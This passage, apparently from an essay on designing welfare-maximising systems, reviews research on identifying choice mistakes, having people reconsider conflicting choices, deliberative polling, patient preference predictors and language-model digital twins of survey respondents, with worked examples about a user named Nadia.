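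The framework therefore gives little guidance on self-control. Suppose Nadia sets a 30-minute limit on her video feed every morning and removes it every night, knowing what she is doing. Many economists would keep the morning choice because she makes it away from temptation. Bernheim replies that one could just as well discard it, because people may fail to appreciate a pleasure properly until it is in front of them. He makes an exception for addiction, where he and Rangel cite evidence that drugs disrupt the brain system that learns which cues predict rewards. To discard Nadia's late-night choices on these grounds, a designer would need similar evidence about video feeds. Kleinberg and his co-authors assume an answer about which choices to count, since their model includes only the preferences of a user's more thoughtful side.

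### Three tests that disagree

Analysts have several tests for finding choices that could be improved. Bernheim and colleagues compared three of them in seven experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. In the main experiment, 999 Americans each made 20 choices, some of which involved risk.

In a typical risky task, people chose between $14 for certain and a 50% chance of $30. The sure amount was always $1 above or $1 below the gamble's average value, so someone who cared only about averages would take the sure amount half the time. Other tasks divided both chances by five, so people chose between a 20% chance of $14 and a 10% chance of $30. Under expected utility theory, this should not change anyone's preference, but people often become more willing to take the riskier option, which economists call the common ratio effect. A system should be as cautious as people are if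 these patterns are preferences, but it should take more risks for them than they would take themselves if the patterns are mistakes.

The first test checks whether participants understood the options. Two-thirds of them filled in a table before each choice, giving the chance and value of every prize. They made errors in 11% of their tables for risky tasks. They took the sure amount 74% of the time, and chose the safer option 15 percentage points less often when the chances of winning were cut proportionally, a pattern known as the common ratio effect. People with correct tables took the sure amount 75% of the time, against 67% for those with errors, and also showed a larger common ratio effect. If misunderstanding had caused the caution, people with correct tables should have been less cautious.

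The researchers included tasks with right answers to see which mistakes this test misses. Every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, but people had to calculate it from a formula, such as 0.5 × $30. They picked the smaller payment 11% of the time, and in about a quarter of these cases they had filled in the table correctly. The test probably misses more errors in risky choices, which are harder to think about.

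The remaining third of the participants filled in their tables only after making all their choices. They rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100, so the researchers could apply the second test. When confidence was below 50, people took the safe option 43% of the time, compared with 78% otherwise, and the common ratio effect reversed. An analyst who discarded the low-confidence choices would conclude that people are, if anything, too willing to gamble.

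The third test checks whether the same pattern appears in tasks with right answers. The same participants got 24% of these tasks wrong, and their errors looked like caution. They picked the counterpart of the sure amount 64% of the time, compared with 76% for the real sure amount in risky tasks. The common ratio effect was 14 points, compared with 17 in the risky tasks. This suggests that people make similar errors in both kinds of task, and therefore that their caution about risk is also a mistake.

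| Test | What it flags | What it implies about caution |
|---|---|---|
| Checking understanding | Choices by people who misdescribe the options | Misunderstanding does not explain it |
| Asking for confidence | Choices that people rate below 50 | Taking the gamble is the suspect choice |
| Matching patterns | Behaviour that is an error in similar tasks with right answers | It is a mistake |

### Why confidence and pattern matching failed

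In a follow-up experiment, 600 new people rated eight possible reasons for their doubts. Some reasons, such as misunderstanding the options or taking a mental shortcut, implied that they might have chosen badly, while others, such as being almost indifferent, did not. For risky choices, a reason that implied a possible mistake got the top rating only 22% of the time, while the riskiness of the chosen option got it half the time. A person who takes a sensible gamble may therefore report low confidence simply because they could lose.

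In tasks with right answers, the top reason people gave for low confidence implied a bad choice 52% of the time, so low confidence means different things in different settings. For risky choices, asking more precisely whether people had made their best decision raised the figure only to 38%. These results depend on people being able to explain their own doubts. But if they can't, an analyst has no grounds for ruling out harmless explanations for those doubts.

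Pattern matching failed mainly because many people thought that the tasks with right answers involved risk. When people filled in the tables before choosing, their errors in these tasks fell from 24% to 11%, and they picked the "sure" option 55% of the time instead of 64%. Their caution in the risky tasks hardly changed. When someone's table showed that they had still mistaken a task for a gamble, they picked the "sure" option 71% of the time, compared with 53% for everyone else. Some of the remaining resemblance seems to come from people who distrusted their own arithmetic and avoided options that required it.

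In 2024, the economist Ryan Oprea used pattern matching to argue that welfare measures should not accommodate these patterns. He has answered a similar criticism by suggesting that people who fail comprehension questions are inattentive and take the same shortcuts in every task. If so, attentive people should be less cautious about real risks, but in the 2026 experiments, people who answered every comprehension question correctly were slightly more cautious.

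The study gives good reason not to discard choices because of low confidence or matching patterns alone. It does not show that caution over $14 is a genuine preference, because the one test that held up also misses errors. The evidence also comes only from small lotteries, and Bernheim and colleagues call for tests in other settings.

### Is there a rational agent inside?

Infante and colleagues object to the whole project, which they call preference purification, a term from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. It means working out what someone would have chosen without errors of reasoning, and counting that as their welfare. The most ambitious versions correct preferences by formula. Suppose a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers contradict each other. In 2001, Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed estimating how much loss aversion and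 distorted probabilities affect such answers, and removing those effects. With enough data, a welfare-maximising system could correct everyone's preferences this way.

Infante and colleagues argue that trying to find people's preferences by removing their errors assumes that each person contains a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They imagine Joe, an ordinary man who is more likely to choose cream cake when the cafeteria displays it prominently, and SuperReasoner, who is like Joe but has perfect information, memory, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows everything about the cake, but he can't work out from that how much to want it, and seeing it may still make him want it more. If so, the effect of the display is not an error of reasoning, and removing Joe's errors will not leave a single preference that stays the same however the cake is displayed.

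Sugden proposes measuring opportunity instead of ranking outcomes. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, explains that on his criterion a person's welfare increases whenever they gain options without losing any. If the company adds an optional limit to Nadia's app, she counts as better off whether or not she uses it. But the criterion cannot compare an app that offers only a limit with one that offers only a reminder, because neither set of options contains the other. It also counts a tempting new feature as a gain, even if she would pay to have it removed. The criterion could help a company design a settings menu, but it doesn't provide the w_i that a welfare-maximising system has to add up.

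Hausman's 2012 defence of purification predates this critique but avoids part of it. As Infante and colleagues describe his view, a preference is a judgement about everything that matters to the person in a comparison, so it can be mistaken. Since he treats preferences only as evidence of well-being, an analyst can discard one formed through inattention or overconfidence as bad evidence, without believing in a hidden agent with better preferences. This gives a reason why we might distrust the mug prices, but no replacement for them. Hausman also counts short-sightedness as a flaw, but Bernheim would not discard a choice for that reason without evidence of a misunderstanding.

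Fumagalli's theory does not require perfect rationality, so it does not need a hidden agent either. Thoma concedes more to Sugden. She argues that it is psychologically unrealistic to suppose that purified preferences already exist in people's heads, but that if they are only what people would prefer in better conditions, they may not reflect what people want now.

Her solution is to start from people's desires about features of the options, such as a snack's taste, price and healthiness. People combine these desires into a preference when they have to choose, but they can do this badly, and their desires may be too vague to determine a preference. Thoma therefore agrees with Sugden that a method shouldn't always produce a complete ranking. But she thinks Bernheim and Rangel's framework avoids this objection, because it leaves options unranked when a change of frame reverses the choice and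 nobody can show that either choice was a mistake.

Thoma's defence is convincing for the basic rule, which doesn't assume an inner agent. It is less convincing for correcting a patient's utilities by formula, because the formula assumes a precise answer that the patient may never have had.

### What to discard, and how to use a range

A system should discard a choice only if it has evidence that the person misunderstood the options or their consequences when they chose. Wrong answers to factual questions about the options are the best evidence. Proof that the person failed a test of a principle the choice depends on, or never saw part of the description, can also be enough. To overrule the choice rather than just discard it, the system also needs to know what the person chooses when they understand.

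Inconsistency, regret and a general lack of confidence are reasons to investigate a choice, but not to discard it. A designer's feeling that a choice is foolish is not evidence of a mistake, since it may only reflect the designer's own tastes. Bernheim and colleagues consider it worse to discard a sound choice than to keep a bad one, because another test may still catch the bad one.

The choices that remain often give a range of values. In the earlier example, Nadia would pay £6 a month for the limit when asked one way and £10 when asked another. Suppose she would pay £4 and £7 for the reminder in the same two frames. The ranges overlap, so a system that compared them directly could not rank the settings. But the limit is worth £2 more to her in one frame and £3 more in the other, so she prefers it in both. The system should therefore compare options within each frame before it works out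 a range.

If the system must pick one setting for several people, it can add up the lowest and highest gains. Suppose for now that a pound matters equally to everyone:

| Person | Lowest gain from the limit over the reminder | Highest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia | +£2 | +£3 |
| Ana | −£1 | +£2 |
| Ben | −£2 | −£1 |
| Total | −£1 | +£4 |

The total could be positive or negative, so we can't tell from this evidence which setting is better. The midpoint is +£1.50, but using it would assume that each end of the range is equally likely to be right. It is better to look for more evidence. If Ana's −£1 were based on a misunderstanding, her gain would be £2 and the total would be between +£2 and +£4. The system must check her other answer just as carefully, because otherwise it could reach any result by investigating only the answers that count against that result.

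If the range still includes zero, the simplest solution is to let each person choose their own setting. If everyone must have the same setting, the system needs a tie-breaking rule, such as choosing the option with the smaller possible loss. Here that option is the limit, which could cost the group £1, while the reminder could cost it £4. This rule reflects an attitude to risk, so people should decide on it openly before the system uses it. The system can also show Ana her two conflicting answers and ask which she stands by.

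## Having people reconsider their choices

In one frame, Ana values the limit at £1 less than the reminder, and in the other at £2 more. Suppose the system shows her both answers and she changes the first to match the second. Her new answer is a reconsidered choice, the choice a person makes after seeing a possible error or conflict in earlier choices. Ana may now understand better what she wants, or she may have noticed that the system was pointing out a contradiction and changed her answer to be helpful. Researchers call the second possibility an experimenter demand effect. A designer needs to know which happened before using her new answer in w_i.

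### Two sessions on retirement plans

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, tested a procedure for getting people to reconsider. (Benjamin also worked on the surveys of well-being described earlier.) They asked 596 students at Cornell University to imagine investing for retirement. All the choices came from one decision tree, in which the amounts are what a person can spend each year from the age of 65. In one version, the person first chooses at 35 between a safe investment that will pay $100,000 and a risky one. If they take the risk, there is an even chance that by 50 the investment has done well or badly. They then choose again:

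| Result at 50 | Safe choice | Risky choice |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $150,000 | Even chance of $225,000 or $108,000 |
| Bad | $72,000 | Even chance of $108,000 or $52,000 |

The students made 37 choices in seven frames. Some screens showed a single decision, some showed the whole tree, and others showed two complete plans side by side. The frame affected what students chose, which it should not do according to the standard theory of rational choice. For example, 25% of students chose one plan over another when the screen showed its gambles in stages, and 43% chose it when the screen showed the overall chances.

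The reconsideration then had four stages:

1. The computer showed each student every pair of choices that conflicted across neighbouring frames, mixed with a random quarter of the pairs that agreed. It asked whether the two situations were "different enough that it makes sense to have different choices". Students who thought the choices should match picked the one they preferred, but they could still decide to keep both or swap both.
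2. The computer looked for cycles in the student's preferences. It invited the student to rank the plans in each cycle or to decline.
3. It repeated the first stage with the choices as they now stood.
4. It repeated the second stage in the same way.

Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students repeated the whole exercise, mostly with different amounts of money. These students revised their choices towards consistency 46.0% of the time when a pair conflicted. When a pair already agreed, they changed it only 1.9% of the time. The share of possible conflicts that occurred fell from 22.4% at the start of the first session to 8.4% at the end of the second.

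Each kind of conflict breaks one rule, or axiom, of the standard theory:

| Rule | Example | Violations at the start | Violations at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore what didn't happen | Choose the same at 50 whether or not the screen shows how else things could have gone | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Plan as you would act | Choose the same for a bad result before it happens as after | 12.3% | 6.1% |
| Ignore what you turned down | Choose the same at 50 whether or not you gave up a sure $100,000 to get there | 13.9% | 14.2% |
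| Match steps to plans | Choose the same plan whether you build it step by step or compare it with another complete plan | 24.1% | 11.0% |
| Match plans to gambles | Choose between two plans as you would between the gambles they amount to | 22.1% | 8.1% |
| Combine the chances | Treat half a chance of half a chance of $225,000 as a quarter of a chance | 26.1% | 8.9% |
| Avoid cycles | If you prefer plan 1 to plan 2 and plan 2 to plan 3, prefer plan 1 to plan 3 | 38.1% | 5.3% |

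Violations of the rule about what you turned down did not fall when students reconsidered. Benjamin and colleagues suspected that people who have given up a sure amount judge later results against it, and reasoned that this should make them take more risks. But the students who broke the rule became more cautious about as often as they became bolder. Some may have real preferences that point in different directions, and others may have been answering at random. Either way, a designer has no grounds for forcing these choices to match.

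### What the placebo rules out

The pairs that already agreed served as a placebo. Students changed only 1.9% of those, so the 46.0% can't be explained just by people changing their answers when somebody asks them to think again.

The students may have wanted to look consistent. They changed the pairs that conflicted and left the others alone, as they would have if they believed that the researchers wanted matching answers. The screens may have encouraged this. Students read that they had chosen one option in one question "but" another in the next, and matching options in different frames had the same letters. Benjamin and colleagues point out both problems. They suggest writing "and" instead of "but", changing the letters between frames, and sometimes giving different options the same letter. They also suggest asking people whether they want to change a reconsidered choice back to the original.

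After revising a conflict, only 0.6% of the students said they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted, though people may not notice or admit this. About 46% said they had made a mistake the first time, and 38% said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for the rule, but the difference matters for a welfare measure because the first describes a corrected error and the second a new preference. Whether the new preference should count depends on how much change in values the designer's idealisation allows.

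The second session, held weeks later, gives better evidence of whether the effects lasted. Conflicts had fallen from 22.4% to 11.0% by the end of the first session and stood at 15.1% at the start of the second, so about two-thirds of the improvement survived. Most students now faced different amounts of money, so they could not have been repeating remembered answers. They had learned something, but they may have learned to avoid contradictions because they thought the researchers disliked them.

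Students' initial choices matched between the two sessions 68.1% of the time, and their reconsidered choices matched 72.2% of the time, compared with about 49% if they had chosen at random. Among students who faced the same amounts of money both times, agreement rose from 72.5% to 77.7%. Reconsidering removed most of the contradictions within a session but made the answers only slightly more stable between sessions. A low rate of contradiction is therefore far from proof that a system has found people's considered preferences.

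Benjamin and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that treats each choice as the result of a fixed attitude to risk plus random error. They estimate that the variance of the errors fell by about 70%, and they found no clear change in average risk aversion. If that holds for other kinds of choice, reconsidering will improve estimates for individuals more than it changes the population average. But the students' choices were hypothetical and concerned retirement, which few 20-year-olds have thought much about.

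### Which rules do people want to follow?

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first offered 110 people, mostly students, a set of rules that could make choices for them. For example, if someone had picked A over B and B over C, the transitivity rule would pick A over C for them. Participants could accept each rule or choose for themselves, and the decisions could affect how much money they took home.

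Participants also saw the opposite of each rule, such as one that would pick C over A. They accepted the real rules about 85% of the time and the opposite ones about 10% of the time. They then made 33 choices between lotteries and other gambles. Those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not.

When someone's choices broke a rule they had accepted, the computer showed them the conflict. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13% and did nothing in 37%.

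The opposite rules are a stricter placebo than pairs that already agree, because the person sees a conflict but has no good reason to resolve it in the rule's favour. Even so, people changed their choices to fit an opposite rule 20% of the time. Some of them must have been confused or going along with whatever the screen suggested. We can't simply subtract 20 from 47, because the few people who had accepted an opposite rule were probably more easily confused than the rest. The results for each rule are more revealing:

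| Rule | Example | Changed choices to fit the rule | Changed choices to fit its opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If you pick a 20% chance of $10 when a 20% chance of $7 is also on offer, don't switch to a 40% chance of $6 when the $7 option goes | 78% | 14% |
| Dominance | Take a 50% chance of $15 over a 40% chance of $15 | 29% | 44% |
| Transitivity | If you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 66% | 0% |
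| Independence | Dividing every chance of winning by five, as in the common ratio tasks, should not change which lottery you pick | 34% | 24% |
| Branch independence | If two tickets both pay $5 on heads, changing this to $10 on both should not change which you pick | 55% | 25% |
| Consistency | Make the same choice when the same options come up again | 79% | 43% |

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed these data in *Reconsidering mistakes*. The original analysis had given more weight to rules that came up in more questions and had treated each person's answers as independent of one another. After correcting for both problems, they found that people were clearly more willing to revise towards the real rule than towards its opposite in only two cases, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. They then ran a new experiment with 451 people on irrelevant alternatives alone and found the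 same pattern with smaller effects.

This does not show that people reject the other four rules. The comparison for consistency is based on seven conflicts with the opposite rule, and the one for branch independence on eight, so only a huge difference would have been detectable. The evidence on independence is stronger. In an online experiment with 500 people, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people changed their choices to fit independence as often as to fit its opposite, 31% of the time in each case. Bayle and colleagues suggest that rules about mixtures of lotteries are harder to understand, so people may not see that they have broken them. If so, a failure to revise may only mean that the explanation didn't work.

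Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Nielsen and Rehbeck. They left out the opposite rules, because an ordinary rule may look better next to an absurd one. They called the rules "choice assistants", and showed people all their choices related to a rule together, including any that already followed it. They also chose lotteries that gave people a reason to break the rules:

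| Chance | Option A pays | Option B pays |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | €0 | €9 |
| 20% | €30 | €9 |
| 42% | €9 | €0 |
| 20% | €0 | €30 |

Both options give a 20% chance of €30, but A gives a 42% chance of €9 and B only 38%. By the dominance rule, everyone should take A. But in the last row A pays nothing and B pays €30, so someone who dreads regretting their choice of A might prefer B.

Herweg and his co-authors tested four rules on 237 students in Bonn. They called a violation a mistake if the person changed their choices to fit the rule and ended up accepting it, and intentional if the person kept breaking the rule and ended up rejecting it. Of the violations that fitted either description, about 70% were intentional. The share was 73% for transitivity, although it is one of the two rules that did best in the reanalysis by Bayle and his co-authors.

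Much of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied revisions only by people who had initially accepted the rule. When Herweg and colleagues did the same, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule, and for transitivity it fell to 43%. Leaving out people who never wanted a rule makes violations look more like mistakes. But if they are included, a person who rejected the rule, broke it and then clicked through the last screens without reading them would count as breaking it on purpose. In about 70% of the intentional cases, the person's view of the rule was the same at the end as at the start.

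The display also affected students' choices. When the researchers showed 112 other students the same lotteries as simple lists of prizes and chances, nobody broke the dominance rule, compared with 52% of students in the main experiment. The lists may have made it obvious that A was better, or may have hidden what people would regret.

A designer should therefore use these rules to find choices worth asking about, and let the person decide whether to follow the rules. Automatically removing every cycle from someone's preferences would be quicker, but it would overrule people who knew what they were doing.

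### Reflecting on values

Conflicts between choices are a narrow starting point for reflection. Nadia's choices could be consistent even if she had never asked herself what she wants from her evenings. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system that uses a language model to question people about what they value.

The person first names a value, such as respect, and comments on several examples of an AI agent's behaviour, which the system picks to be as varied as possible. The language model guesses which features the person is judging by and suggests others they might consider. The person explains why these do or don't matter. If this changes their mind, they go back and comment on the examples again. Once they say that their view is stable, the system asks about the cases it finds hardest to judge. It measures its uncertainty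 about each case as

U = 1 − |p₁ − p₀|,

where p₁ is the probability it gives to "respectful" and p₀ the probability it gives to "disrespectful". With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 the uncertainty is 0.2, and with 0.55 and 0.45 it is 0.9. The system keeps asking about the most uncertain case until U falls below a set threshold. It then uses the whole conversation to judge new cases as that person would.

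Blair and colleagues tried this with 21 people who judged whether an agent picking apples among other agents' orchards was respectful, and nine who judged dilemmas for self-driving cars. Each person then labelled 50 new cases. The system predicted these labels 9–12% more accurately than a version that collected comments on examples without a reflective dialogue.

This is good evidence that the dialogue helps a system to predict people's judgements. It is weaker evidence that the dialogue improves those judgements, because people labelled the cases after the conversation. If the model suggested that ownership of the orchard might matter, a participant might have started to use ownership as a test, which would make their labels easier to predict. Asking some people to label the cases without any dialogue would show how much the dialogue changed people's views. To save time, the researchers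 limited each person to one round of each kind of questioning, so they did not test whether people's views settle over more rounds.

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman used a language model differently, to interview people about a difficult situation, such as advising someone who is considering an abortion. The model summarises each person's values, meaning what they think it is important to pay attention to in that situation. Participants then read stories about someone who moves from one of these values to another, and say whether that person has become wiser. Their answers form a "moral graph", in which arrows point from each value to those that people consider wiser in that situation.

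In a trial with 500 Americans, 89% said the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value did not come out on top. These figures show that people liked the process, but not that the values judged wiser were better for anyone. A well-told story can make almost any change look like growth, so one test would be to show other participants the same change in reverse. If they also thought the person had become wiser, the graph's arrow between the two values would reflect the storytelling.

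A follow-up paper, *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), by a team that includes Edelman, Lowe and Klingefjord, argues that utility functions and preference rankings are poor at separating lasting values from passing wants. The team proposes "thick" models of value, which give values more structure so that a system can apply them to new situations. For Nadia, such a model might record that she uses the feed to stay close to her sister, which would help to predict how she would feel about a new messaging feature. It still wouldn't measure how much the feature raised her w_i.

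### Deliberating in groups

Other people can raise considerations that Nadia would never have thought of alone. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answer a survey, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small moderated groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. In September 2019, the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend called America in One Room. A control group answered the same surveys but did not attend.

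The participants changed their views a great deal on some of the most divisive issues. Among Republicans, for example, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live and work in the United States fell from about 80% to about 40%. The control group lets the researchers separate the effects of the weekend from those of events in the news, but they can't use it to tell whether people were persuaded by the arguments, the experts or spending time with friendly strangers who disagreed with them.

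Fishkin and colleagues surveyed both groups again about a year later and reported the results in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024). Attendees still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they said they had voted. Few other studies of reflection have looked for such a lasting effect on behaviour. But a lasting change in someone's vote does not establish that they kept each of their new opinions.

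Participants in a deliberative poll also answer questions about what the country should do, and their answers can differ from what would be best for them personally. A system could use such a poll to decide how much weight the worst off should get, but the poll would be poorly suited to finding out when Nadia's videos should stop.

### A protocol for asking again

The system should first check that there is a conflict to resolve. *Dominance and transitivity* (Birnbaum, 2023) had 220 people judge each problem four times to separate random slips from real violations. Suppose Nadia slips on one answer in ten. Two of her answers to the same question will differ 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. If her answers also differ about 18% of the time between two frames, the frames probably make no difference to her, and the system can average out the noise. If they differ 40% of the time, she has something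 to reconsider.

The system then shows her the two choices side by side, with the relevant facts about each option. It describes the difference neutrally, says what she would give up either way, and lets her keep either answer, keep both or swap them. It also asks for her reasons, including whether she made a mistake or has changed what she wants. The designer should add these controls for at least some users:

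| Control | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|
| Pairs of choices that already agree | People who change answers whenever the system asks |
| Pairs that differ for a good reason, presented as if they conflicted | People who want to look consistent |
| An offer to change a reconsidered choice back | People who accept any suggestion |
| A group that answers again later without reconsidering | Changes that would have happened anyway |

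If users revise their choices in 46% of the real conflicts and 16% of the false ones, the designer has evidence that users are not revising only to comply. The designer still should not treat every revision as genuine.

Deciding when to stop is harder, because people stop making changes both when they have settled their views and when they are bored. In one version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, participants had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, so they accepted more rules and faced more conflicts. They left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. Short sessions a few weeks apart are therefore better than one long one. The system can stop when Nadia's answers at the start of a session match her answers at the end of the previous one about as often as she gives the same answer to a repeated question. It also needs a limit, such as three sessions, because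 some of her preferences may never settle. Even after eight rounds of reconsideration, the Cornell students' conflicts had not clearly stopped declining.

What the system records should depend on how each conflict ends:

| What the person does | What the system records |
|---|---|
| Changes an answer and repeats the new one weeks later | The new answer |
| Changes an answer and later changes it back | A range that covers both |
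| Keeps both answers because the situations differ | A separate value for each situation |
| Says that the options are equally good | A difference of about zero |
| Doesn't know, or stops responding | The original range, marked as unresolved |

The label in the last row matters because someone who has thought hard and remains torn can have the same range as someone who closed the window. In the retirement study, when students declined to rank the plans in a cycle, 46% said they didn't know which they preferred and only 15% said the plans were equally good, so treating all of them as indifferent would usually have been wrong.

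If Ana settles on −£1, the total for the three users will be between −£1 and +£1, so the system still can't determine which setting is better for the group. If she never settles, the total stays as uncertain as before.

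## Predicting what people would want on reflection

Ana may need three sessions to settle on an answer, and a company with 50 million users can't offer that to everyone. It can take a sample of users through the protocol and predict what the rest would have concluded:

1. Recruit 2,000 users at random, give them the diary and the reconsideration sessions, and record the limit each one settles on.
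2. Collect the information about them that the system holds on everyone, such as viewing history and the answer to one short question.
3. Use 1,600 of these people to fit a model that predicts the settled limit from that information.
4. Test the model on the other 400, whose settled limits played no part in fitting it.
5. Apply it to everybody else, and keep a range around each prediction.

The model has to be tested on people left out of its training data, not just on new questions, because most of its predictions will be for people who have never done the sessions. Applying the model to everyone also assumes that the sample resembles the other users. People who agree to keep a diary may already be unhappy with the feed, in which case the model will predict stricter limits than most users would choose.

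A designer can put each person's data into a language model's prompt and ask the model to answer as that person would, instead of fitting one to the data. Most of the recent research does this.

### Deciding for patients who cannot speak

Doctors face a version of this problem when a patient is unconscious and has left no instructions. A relative is then supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgment. Researchers test relatives by describing hypothetical illnesses to patients who can still answer and asking the relatives to predict the patients' choices. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) reviewed 16 such studies, with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, and found that relatives and other surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them as surrogate or had already discussed treatment with them.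 For scenarios involving cognitive impairment, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a median accuracy of 71%, with results from 33% to 100%. It also lists two studies from the 1990s in which relatives who had heard the patient's views predicted better, so the value of such conversations is uncertain.

High accuracy can mean very little when almost everyone wants the same thing. In a study of stroke decisions, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients said whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment, and their relatives predicted the answer correctly 96% of the time. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so predicting that choice for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time. The relatives identified one of the five patients who would have refused.

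In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, they wanted to survey many people about their circumstances, their values and the treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would probably have chosen. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) instead proposed a language model trained on material by or about the individual patient.

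A year later, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reported the first test of a machine-learning predictor. It used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used data that a hospital would probably have, and a third added information about personal preferences. The researchers repeatedly fitted the models on four-fifths of the people and tested them on the rest. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models predicted participants' preferences more accurately than their partners did.

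The comparison with partners is informative because both answered the same question about the same people. The 70.6% accuracy is harder to interpret alone, because if 65% of people want resuscitation, predicting "yes" for everyone would be almost as accurate.

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) treat the Swiss models as an early prototype of their idea, and point out that the developers include two critics who had doubted it was feasible. They are still working on the language-model version. They concede that nobody can check a prediction with a patient who has lost capacity, and that a patient who recovers may have changed. They recommend testing predictors on people who can still answer, including some who are close to losing capacity. Even those people's answers may change. *Artificial intelligence and medical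 futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients unpredictably changed their preferences about end-of-life care.

### Copies of survey respondents

A digital twin is a model that uses data about a particular person to answer questions as that person would. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about their life and opinions, and the researchers put the whole transcript into a language model's prompt. The twins answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour.

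The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart, and gave the same answer 81% of the time. The twins matched the participants' first answers 69% of the time. Park and colleagues divided each twin's accuracy by the rate at which its participant repeated their own answers. The average of these ratios, 85%, has become the best-known result in the field.

Dividing by self-agreement makes sense because nobody should expect a model to predict a person better than the person's own next answer does. But the ratio can flatter a predictor. Suppose a model predicts 68% of people's answers to a yes-or-no question, and 80% of people repeat their own answer on retest. Suppose also that 60% of them say yes:

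| Prediction | Accuracy | Share of self-agreement |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" for everyone | 60% | 75% |
| The model | 68% | 85% |
| The person's own answer on retest | 80% | 100% |

The model reaches 85% of the attainable level, but a guess that uses no information about anyone reaches 75%. The model gains 8 of the 20 points between that guess and self-agreement, or 40%.

The average can also hide errors that fall mostly on one group. The model would score 68% if it were right about 90% of the people who say yes but only 35% of those who say no, which is worse than a coin toss.

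A model's accuracy could exceed a person's self-agreement, because both of the person's answers contain slips. If everyone has a settled view and reports it 89% of the time, a person's two answers will agree about 80% of the time. A model that always identified the settled view would be right 89% of the time, and 68% is only about three-quarters of that maximum.

### Predicting the person or the average

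Recent tests show how much difference the comparison makes. Park and colleagues revised their study in 2026 with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gave it survey answers as well as interviews. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, re-examined twins from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans answered more than 500 questions. The two tests define accuracy differently, so the figures are comparable only within a row:

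| Test | Same prediction for everyone | Twin | Person on retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, 2026 revision | 59.3% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Ahn and colleagues, Twin-2K-500 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 81.6% |

The new digital twins in the Park study close about two-thirds of the accuracy gap between guessing the most common answer and using the person's own retest. The twins in Twin-2K-500 are 89% as accurate as people's own retests, but less accurate than giving everyone the average answer.

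Ahn and colleagues explain this by splitting each answer into the question's average answer and the person's deviation from it. Nadia, for example, might care more than most people about sleep and less than most about status. About 61% of the variation in these deviations persisted when people answered again a median of four weeks later. The twins' predictions accounted for 5.3% of the variation, or about a tenth of what was stable. Most of the stable part was specific to particular questions. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of that part, while the twin's prediction recovered about 10%.

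Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited people from the same dataset to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, from privacy to luxury shopping. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, they found:

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Average correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
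| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Nearly all of the twins' accuracy came from predictions the model would have made about anyone. The twins also saved little work in estimating averages. Peng and colleagues calculated that the twins' average answer was about as accurate as the average from asking ten people.

The Park revision is more encouraging. Its 200 twins agreed with their own person 73% of the time and with a simulation that had no personal information 64% of the time. The newer model may be part of the reason, but the data were also more closely related to the questions. The interviews directly answered about one question in ten and gave grounds for inferring the answer to about four more. In economic games, where people decided how to share money, the twins predicted choices no better than the average choice did. Ahn and colleagues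 similarly found that twins captured far more of people's individual views on policy than on other subjects. Nadia's viewing history may therefore be quite useful for predicting when she would want her feed to stop, but almost useless for predicting whether she would want resuscitation.

Short interviews can still be useful. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, the accuracy of twins built only from interviews fell from 69.4% to 67.1%. A designer could probably learn more by giving short, relevant interviews to many people than by giving long, general ones to a few.

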